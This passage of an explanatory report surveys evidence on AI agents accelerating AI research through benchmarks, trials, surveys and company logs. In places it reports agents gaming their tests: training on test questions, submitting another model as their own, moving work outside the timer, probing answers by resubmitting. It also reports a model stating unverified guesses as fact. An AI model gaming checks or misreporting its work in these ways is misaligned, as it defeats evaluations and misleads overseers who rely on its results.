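Cheating can also carry over to new problems. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. This effect came from what the agents had read and involved no training. But Faisal reports that Anthropic found something similar in training, where models that learned to cheat went on to more serious misbehaviour. A laboratory that extends reinforcement learning to a new field with a grader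 that can be cheated may therefore damage the model's work in fields where its graders were sound.

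## Tests of AI agents on AI research tasks

A research benchmark has the same parts as a training environment. An agent gets a research task, some starting code or data, and a fixed amount of time and computing power, and a grader scores the result. Such benchmarks measure how well agents do a piece of AI research after someone else has chosen the problem and built the grader. The more useful ones also include skilled people's results on the same task.

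### From rerunning papers to training models

CORE-Bench requires the least of the agent, which gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that the best score on the benchmark's hardest tasks rose from 21.5% in September 2024, for an agent using GPT-4o, to 95.5% in December 2025, for Claude Opus 4.5. One of the benchmark's creators then declared it solved.

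OpenAI's PaperBench is much harder, because the agent gets the paper without its code and has to write everything from scratch. A model grades the result against a detailed rubric that the paper's authors helped write. In April 2025, the month OpenAI released o3, the best agent scored 21%. On a subset of the papers, machine-learning researchers with doctoral training reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for o1.

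MLE-bench consists of 75 past contests from the website Kaggle, in which entrants build a predictive model from supplied data. In October 2024, an agent using o1 won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. An agent using Gemini 3 had reached 64.4% by February 2026, according to Clark, so the test could still measure further improvement.

METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended engineering tasks that human experts also attempted. In the original 2024 tests, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Agents found the easy improvements quickly but made little progress after that, so a comparison at a single time limit can be misleading.

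PostTrainBench is closest to the work the forecast depends on. The agent gets a small base model, which can continue a text but has not learned to follow instructions, along with a target test and ten hours on one H100 chip. It has to find or generate training data, choose a method, train the model and repeat the process. In March 2026, models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2%, according to *PostTrainBench* (2026), while versions tuned by the base models' own developers averaged 51.1%.

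*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives newer scores for Qwen3-4B, one of the base models. The table shows its scores on four of the seven tests and the weighted average of all seven.

| Who trained the model | Calling functions | School mathematics | Medical answers | Open-ended chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 0.0 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0 | 64.0 | 20.9 | 8.0 | 27.5 |
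| Kimi K3 | 0.0 | 76.4 | 34.9 | 28.5 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 32.6 | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5 | 75.0 | 27.5 | 13.6 | 36.5 |
| The developer | 84.0 | 82.2 | 29.6 | 49.2 | 44.8 |

On this base model, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's version, and stronger agents were available by November. The 36.5% is not comparable with the 23.2% from March, which was an average over four base models. The agents' results also varied widely between tasks. Kimi K3 did better than the developer on medical answers but left the model unable to call functions. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on tasks where a program can check the result and very badly on open-ended chat, as would be expected if agents also do better research when they have a good grader.

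The developer's version is hard to compare fairly with the agents' models because it has to handle a wide range of tasks, while the agents could train a separate model for each test. But the developer had far more computing time than the agents, who were limited to ten hours on one chip. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading the developer's finished model and submitting it as their own.

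### Speeding up training code

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

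The exact figures are uncertain. Anthropic later found that the test had run on whichever processor was free, which affected the timings. It repeated the test on fixed hardware in June 2026 and measured speedups of 3.95 times for Opus 4, 61 times for Mythos Preview and 70 times for the newer Claude Mythos 5. The document reporting these results also lists Mythos Preview's original score as 42, not 52. By any of these figures, the speedup still grew 14- to 17-fold in a year.

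The comparison with people is harder to interpret, and a ratio of 52 to 4 does not make the model thirteen times as good as a researcher. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not translate into faster training of real models. A person could also exceed a 4-fold speedup with more time. On another of Anthropic's tasks, speeding up a program for an AI chip, the company equates a 4-fold speedup with one hour of human work and a 200-fold speedup with eight hours.

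Anthropic's other tasks have more demanding human thresholds:

| Task | Claude Mythos 5 | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a program for an AI chip | 431 times | 300 times in 40 hours |
| Forecast a time series (lower is better) | 4.51 | 5.3 in 40 hours |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 29.5 | 12 in 4 hours |
| Write a compiler for a new language | 85.3% | 90% in 40 hours |

The compiler task was the only one in the suite on which Mythos 5 scored below the top human threshold. Anthropic had used the suite to rule out dangerous research ability, since a model that failed such tasks could hardly automate research. Once models passed nearly all the tasks, the results could no longer rule out that ability. By September 2026, Anthropic had stopped running the tasks on Claude Mythos 5.1, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

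Capable models can also score badly by stopping early. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 33x on the training-code test, compared with 51x for its predecessor, because it usually judged the result good enough after one round of follow-up improvements and stopped.

### Improving code that experts have already tuned

Large speedups are easy to achieve when the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement. Agents' performance on code that good engineers have already optimized is a better guide to what they could add at a leading laboratory.

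In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported results from AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one of the core calculations in Gemini's own training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

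For a company of Google's size, these savings are worth a lot of money, but they add little to the pace of research. If software efficiency triples every year, a 1% improvement equals about three days of ordinary progress. Speeding up the calculation by 23% improved training time by only 1%, which implies that the calculation took only about a twentieth of that time. The rest of the training process therefore limited the overall gain.

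In 2026 agents began to beat public records for training speed. One contest is to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5 cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.83 by training on shrunken images first and full-size ones later. Researchers had long used this method on larger image collections, but nobody had applied it to this contest. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 considered the idea but did not try it, and neither beat the record.

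Fable's own score showed a 22% improvement, but an audit confirmed only 7.6%. Fable had moved some of the work to before timing began and added a 60-second pause to let the chip cool.

The NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, is closer to the work of an AI company. Two regular contributors estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or about $2,400 in wages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both found real improvements to a record from March 2026, but people were more cost-effective for budgets above about $3,000. Most of the agents' spending went to experiments. The apparent gains from the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when the evaluators measured them again.

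Later models do better. Before Mythos 5.1 was released, METR tested it on a cheaper version of the speedrun and found it markedly better than Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models on similar tasks. Training on speedruns may not make a model better at other kinds of research.

### Choosing the next step

Optimising code takes more persistence than judgement. To test judgement, Anthropic looked through real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal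 or the researcher's choice was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

This result doesn't show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked these moments for the researcher's bad choices. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 other moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If the win rates from the two sets of moments held generally, the model would beat the researcher on average only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were bad.

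The judge also had evidence that the researcher's choice had been unproductive for a while, whereas nobody had tried the model's proposal, so it could still look promising. This bias makes 64% hard to interpret as an absolute level. The rise from 51% is better evidence, since the same bias favoured both models.

### An open problem in AI safety

Agents chose their own methods and ran their own experiments for days in Anthropic's most ambitious test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

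The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that brings the student to 70% using only the teacher's labels recovers half of the performance gap.

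Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then worked a combined 800 hours over five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000 in model use and computing power. The human effort probably cost almost as much. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in a later study.

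So the agents did far better for similar money. But the two researchers had only tuned existing methods, and the agents had that work to build on. People also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much as the researchers had.

The 97% is probably somewhat inflated too. Agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whichever version happened to score well on the test. Some also found correct answers by changing their answer to one test question, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the cheats, but Wen and colleagues had predicted none of them, and the agents found new ones when the researchers blocked the old ones.

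The best method also worked fairly well in other subjects. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, where the human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the programming results worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems. It gained only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it was one that had recovered 78% in the original experiment. The trial is therefore evidence that methods from small models can fail on large ones, but it doesn't show how the best method would perform.

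A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, got further. Agents using Opus 4.8 trained small models to correct ten faults, including deception and flattery. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from human safety researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison was uneven because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

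Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score and needed only about 2,000 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72% of the gap.

This is the strongest case from 2026 of an agent improving the training of a frontier-scale model, and it weakens the objection that such methods work only on toy problems. The results may have transferred better partly because the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner let them optimise a single benchmark, the results did not generalise. But Anthropic did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiment also concerned a model's behaviour rather than its abilities,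 so it is only indirect evidence about how fast agents could make models more capable.

### Making the task as well as solving it

None of these benchmarks requires an agent to build tasks and rewards for a field without a grader, which domain extension requires. PostTrainBench comes closest, since an agent may create any training material. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raise scores on it, including one that generates new training data and uses reports on the model's weaknesses to decide what to generate next. But in PostTrainBench the target test already exists, and the agent knows which test it is. An agent that extends training to contract drafting would first have to work out what a good contract is and how to recognise one.

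RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks in bulk so that agents can attempt them and a model can learn from the recorded attempts. This makes AI research itself a training domain, but it also makes the benchmarks less informative, because a high score may come from practice on very similar tasks.

Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in safety research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without exploiting them. Their experience supports this, since people put a lot of effort into making the test hard to cheat and still failed to foresee what the agents would do.

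### Problems without a score

All these tests give the agent a problem worth solving, and most let it check its progress as often as it likes. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, quoted in the Anthropic system card, suggests how much this matters. The model did very well on the speedrun but performed below expert level on an open-ended research task and on a test of conceptual arguments. METR tentatively thinks that a significant part of AI research has sparser and more expensive feedback than evaluations usually provide, and so depends more on foresight.

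Anthropic's newer internal test, CoBench, has a less clearly defined goal than a speedrun. The agent gets the company's code, logs and messages as they were on a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The agent doesn't have to notice the problem or decide that it is worth investigating, because someone had already done both. Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

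Everyday use also exposes failures that a grader would normally catch on a benchmark, where a lower score would prompt the agent to look again. In a sample of 886 internal uses of Mythos 5, Anthropic counted 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In one case, it called a software release healthy after checking for only one kind of error, while 77,000 errors of another kind piled up.

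Judgement may matter less than this suggests. Clark argues that AI mostly advances when people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which takes few brilliant ideas. Wen and colleagues add that an agent with poor judgement might still succeed by trying a great many things.

That depends on trials being cheap. Each of the roughly 150 attempts in the August study took about half an hour on one chip, or 75 chip-hours in all. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the search cost about $225. If each attempt needed 1,000 chips for a day, the same search would cost $10.8 million, and a company would want somebody to choose the experiments carefully.

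Agents can search for methods on small models and try only the best ones on large models, as human researchers do. But a method can look better or worse on a small model than it would on a large one. In the weak-to-strong experiment, methods that used reinforcement learning mostly failed because the student was too weak for them, and Wen and colleagues think some might work on a more capable model. An agent that chose methods by their scores would have discarded them.

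## Trials and surveys of researchers who work with AI

The benchmarks tested agents working alone. In AI companies, people and agents work together, so the forecast also depends on how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Randomised trials measure this difference by letting people use AI on some tasks but not others, while surveys rely on people's own estimates.

### METR's first trial

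*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, mostly bug fixes and new features that would take up to two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

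Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

Earlier studies had mostly found that AI helped. One reported a 56% speedup, but the task was to write a very simple web server, a common exercise that is probably well represented in the models' training data. Others counted lines of code or submitted changes, both of which can increase without more work getting done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before randomizing them, and the projects' usual reviewers kept the quality of the finished work high.

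The trial's result was never a good guide to AI research. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, whereas AI researchers more often write small new programs to test ideas. The developers also knew the projects extremely well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The models tested are now long out of date. The trial is still relevant because the developers' beliefs about how much AI sped them up differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points, and the surveys depend entirely on such beliefs.

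### Why the second trial was harder to interpret

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Both returning and new developers took less time with AI on average, but neither result rules out zero effect. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

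By then many developers were used to coding agents such as Claude Code, and some refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some developers didn't finish the submitted tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation further.

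Suppose, for example, that AI cuts the time a developer needs for half of their work by 10% and for the other half by 70%, an overall saving of 40%. If the developer submits only the first kind of task to a trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

The bias in METR's trial is probably smaller than that, because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have dropped out. But the missing developers are the keenest users of AI and the most like the staff of an AI company. METR thinks its figures are probably a lower bound and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the data only very weak evidence of how much more.

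The time spent on a task had become hard to define because people often worked on something else while an agent ran. Some developers also said they chose different tasks with agents, or that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions.

METR has considered several other designs. Shorter and better-paid experiments would make it easier to find people willing to give up AI for a while. Setting everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but would make the trial much less realistic. A trial could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but this would deter even more of the keen users and give less precise results.

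### What people report

A well-run trial can establish whether AI made a particular kind of task faster for a particular group of people. It provides little evidence about people who refuse to work without AI, and the models have usually changed by the time the results are published. A survey can include those people, cover a whole job instead of single tasks, and be repeated within weeks, but it measures only what respondents believe. A rise in the speedup they report from one survey to the next would still be informative if their bias stayed the same, but nobody knows whether it does.

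The table gives the main surveys from 2026, with all results as multiples of what respondents would achieve without AI.

| Survey | Respondents | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4.6, February | 16 | Productivity | Median 2, range 1.3 to 8 |
| METR, February to April | 349 | Speed at current tasks | Median 3 |
| METR, February to April | 349 | Value of work produced | Medians 1.4 to 2 |
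| Anthropic, on Claude Mythos Preview, March | 130 | Output on the same kinds of projects | Median about 4 |

METR's respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. They were not a random sample, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and many of the other respondents came from its staff's own networks. METR told respondents to judge the value of their work by what they, their team or their managers would find valuable. It asked about this value in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of last month's value they could have delivered without AI.

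METR expected the first and third questions to give roughly the same result, but they did not. METR also expected people to give larger numbers for copies, because four people working side by side usually get less done than one person working four times as fast, but the answers showed no clear sign of this. Respondents may not have distinguished the questions very carefully.

The median respondent also thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's first trial was under way in March 2025. Developers in that trial thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast, but it had actually slowed them down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so the 1.3 estimate could still be right, but the trial is the only case in which anyone has compared such a belief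 with a measurement.

METR had other reasons to doubt the reported gains. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial, though they may also do work that AI helps with less. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. It found public output from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

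On the other hand, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, which suggests the benefit is substantial. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and employers get most of the benefit of their employees' extra work.

Anthropic asked a simpler question in its surveys of people much closer to the research. The older *Claude at Work Survey* had staff choose from bands, such as getting 20% to 40% more done in the same time, and let them decide what counted as getting more done. For the more specific March 2026 poll, Anthropic says it asked staff on the research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than staff reported.

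In late 2026, Cotra cited informal staff reports of an uplift of about 12, but their sample and question are unknown, so they deserve less weight than the poll. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the rise from 2 to 4 between Anthropic's two earlier surveys equals about 16-fold growth a year, but he doubts the absolute level. The first survey had only 16 people, so much of the rise could come from who happened to answer.

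### How a fourfold answer can mean very little

METR gives an example of how gains in speed and gains in value can differ. A researcher uses AI to build a small website in 4 hours of a 40-hour week and spends the other 36 hours working as usual. The website would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report having worked 3.9 times as fast.

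Now suppose the website is only as useful as 8 hours of the researcher's ordinary work. The week was then worth 44 ordinary hours, so the value of the work rose by a factor of 1.1, and labour uplift is also 1.1.

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors in the company's service by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same, but Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done. The fixes were clearly worth having, but since nobody had started on them earlier, they were presumably not worth four years of an engineer's time.

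In March, Anthropic asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of these cases. But those projects can still include extra work that takes little effort with AI. At METR, for example, people have redone a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Similarly, a team that runs four times as many experiments has produced four times the output, but it usually learns less from the later experiments than from the first ones.

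A researcher who used to run one project and now has agents running four may report four times the output, even if each project takes as long as before. This is like having a larger staff. Ryan Greenblatt considers serial acceleration, in which each project finishes sooner, much more useful. Finishing sooner matters because some research can't start until earlier research is done.

Finally, people may judge a new model too early. In the discussion of Redwood Research's post on the 4x figure, one reader observed that people who have just received a better model tend to think of the tasks that used to take most of their time and are now quick, and have not yet noticed which slow tasks now take up their day.

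In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or that the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

### The dispute over the 4x figure

Greenblatt had published a much lower estimate before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he guessed that AI was as useful to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as working 1.6 times as fast would be, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Surveys usually ask how much longer people's current work would take without AI. He thought the same engineers might answer 3 to 20 times as long, because they had moved towards tasks where AI helps most and tasks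 they could not have done without it. He also thought that the code written with AI was sloppier and that people understood it less well.

People often compare the 1.6 figure with Anthropic's 4, as Todd does, but the 1.6 figure covers only research engineering and predates the Mythos announcement. After the announcement, Redwood Research published revised guesses of 1.75 for engineering and 1.55 for all research labour. Greenblatt had put the overall figure at about 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.5. He based these estimates on using the models and talking to Anthropic's employees, and described them as low-confidence, so anyone sceptical of surveys has as much reason to be sceptical of his estimates.

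Greenblatt mainly objected that Anthropic had published a striking number without saying what question it had asked or how long people had spent answering. If the fourfold acceleration had been real, he would have cut his median forecast for AI that fully automates coding from about four years away to 1.3. Anthropic later published more about the survey's method with Claude Opus 4.7, which Greenblatt welcomed.

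The two sides disagreed less about the overall pace of research than the headline figures suggest. In a podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei estimated that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. In April, Greenblatt estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, which is almost exactly the same estimate if Amodei's "total speedup" also meant overall progress.

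In February 2026, before the March poll, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a staff survey. METR's review found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier research had shown that such answers can be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the report's conclusion, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

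METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report also relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not made public, so few outsiders could have checked the Opus 4.6 survey. Anthropic had used this survey to reassure people, whereas others used the March poll to argue that AI research was speeding up dramatically, but the objection about calibration applies equally to both. The March poll had about eight times as many respondents as the survey's 16, but a larger sample doesn't help if everyone overestimates.

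METR also published a higher estimate than Greenblatt's. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person instead of self-reports. His basic estimate of 2.8 falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code.

The biggest uncertainty in Kwa's estimate is how much of the extra code is padding. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Adjusting for padding by a factor of 1.83, which is within that range, reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. But Kwa also assumed that AI gives no help outside coding. If it made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise to 3.2. His central estimate is about 2.5.

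Much of the difference between Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates comes from timing. Kwa used code from the second quarter of 2026, while Greenblatt gave his estimate of 1.6 just as the first quarter ended. In the first quarter, code per person was 5.8 times its old level, for which Kwa's basic model, corrected for padding in the same way, gives an uplift of about 1.8. Like Greenblatt's 1.6, this is far below 4. It is close to his 1.75 for engineering, but it covers a researcher's entire output, for which he guessed 1.55.

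The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic in November 2026 suggests a much higher uplift by then. By Greenblatt's conversion from labour to progress, doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 5.3, which is 3.4 times his spring estimate. His estimates had risen by only about a fifth between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Either his spring estimate was too low, uplift grew far faster afterwards, or something other than AI labour accounts for part of the doubling. The staff's informal figure of 12 would more than explain the doubling. None of this supports the 4x figure for March, because uplift could have been 1.6 or 2.5 in the spring and still have passed 5 by the autumn.

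### What researchers say holds them back

In Forethought's interviews, the AI researchers who named slow experiments as the main limit were answering a hypothetical question. The interviews took place before July 2025, when Becker and colleagues cited them. Most of the interviewees' own work would still have been slow at the time, so they were mainly predicting a bottleneck rather than describing one they had experienced.

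When Anthropic collected comments from its staff in May 2026, they had more experience of handing work to AI models, and they talked more about judgement. One wrote that people have ideas, while models can "implement, test and evaluate them" about ten times as fast as before. Another thought people still had the advantage in "seeing the bigger picture". Anthropic chose which comments to publish, so we can't tell from them how common these views are.

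An outside group that tested an early version of Mythos Preview described a similar weakness. It gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The group estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement those four. But the model judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic still placed the later Mythos 5 well below its human engineers at automated AI research. That is compatible with a high uplift, since an assistant can save researchers a great deal of time without being able to replace them.

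The two constraints are closely related. Suppose a team can run ten experiments a week and used to have 12 worthwhile ideas, so it tested nearly all of them. If agents help it come up with 60 ideas and prepare them all for testing, but it has no more chips, it can test only one in six, and its progress depends heavily on picking the right ones. The researchers may call this a shortage of compute or of judgement, and either more chips or better choices would help.

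Anthropic likewise reports that Claude has helped staff across the company produce far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. It also says human code review has become a bottleneck. This bottleneck may be easier to remove, because Anthropic already uses Claude to review every proposed code change, while nobody can check a research direction as quickly.

### The missing trial of environment building

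No trial or survey has measured whether AI speeds up the building of environments or graders. METR's trials covered maintaining open-source software. Its survey asked people how they divided their time, but METR has published nothing on building environments or graders. Anthropic's 130 respondents came from across its research teams and may have included people who build environments, but the company has given no separate figure for them. The best evidence still comes from the interviews with builders, who said that how fast they could produce good tasks depended more on experts' time than on coding.

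Copying METR's design would not be enough for a trial of people building environments. METR could measure completion time because experienced maintainers reviewed each change before accepting it. Automatic checks are much less strict. In a separate study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. An environment has no such maintainer, so a builder who finishes in half the time may have left a loophole that nobody notices until a model trains in the environment.

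A useful trial would ask experts in a field such as contract law to build tasks and graders, randomly assign which of them may use AI, and record their hours. The experimenters would then train identical models, one on each group's tasks, and compare them on a test that neither group had seen. If the group with AI used fewer hours for each point of improvement, AI would have reduced the expert time needed to extend reinforcement learning to that field. A laboratory could run this trial with the contractors it already pays. It would have to keep the group without AI from secretly using a language model, which one of the interviewed researchers already worries about.

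## AI companies' internal records

AI companies can log what every coding agent does, how much code each person merges and what their chips are used for. These logs include the keen users who refuse to join trials, and they don't depend on people's estimates of their own productivity. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures from their logs in 2026. The figures are good evidence of how much work agents do at these companies, but much weaker evidence of how much that work speeds up research.

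### OpenAI's automated intern

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", which it had announced the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements, so the announcement deserves less weight than the figures that came with it.

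When an agent works "under human direction", a person can step in as often as necessary. OpenAI had a model classify researchers' sessions with coding agents by outcome and by how long each task would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they did fewer than 30% without help. An agent that finishes several days' work has therefore probably had some help.

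The success rates also cover only tasks for which the classifier could determine the outcome. It is much harder to tell whether an agent interpreted an ambiguous experiment correctly than whether a crashed job ran again. Agents have generally done worse where results are hard to check, so their success rate across all research work is probably lower.

OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents were by then completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. These differences may partly explain why staff estimates of uplift vary so much, since an engineer on one team could find agents indispensable while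 a colleague on another found them of little use.

### How heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent running around the clock logs three per day. The ratio measures runtime, not discoveries or productivity (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). It would fall if the agents did the same work faster.

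The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI counts anyone in the research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Anthropic paid researchers $150 an hour in its August study, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. At that rate, the median researcher's agents cost about half a researcher's daily pay, and the top tenth's agents cost nearly six times that pay. Udinmwen reports that by November some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth a day.

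OpenAI's spending on its researchers' use of agents suggests that the company thinks the agents are of some use. But the spending is a poor measure of how useful they are, because running its own models costs OpenAI less than it charges customers, and researchers who don't pay the bill have little reason to economise.

OpenAI also classified the agents' work using an Epoch AI scheme that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing results, and communicating them. In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share.

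That last result is less informative than it looks, because OpenAI measured the shares in tokens, the word fragments that models write. An agent can recommend a research direction in a paragraph, but carrying it out may take thousands of lines of code. Planning would therefore be a small share of the tokens even if agents made all the decisions. OpenAI gives better evidence that they don't by stating directly that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

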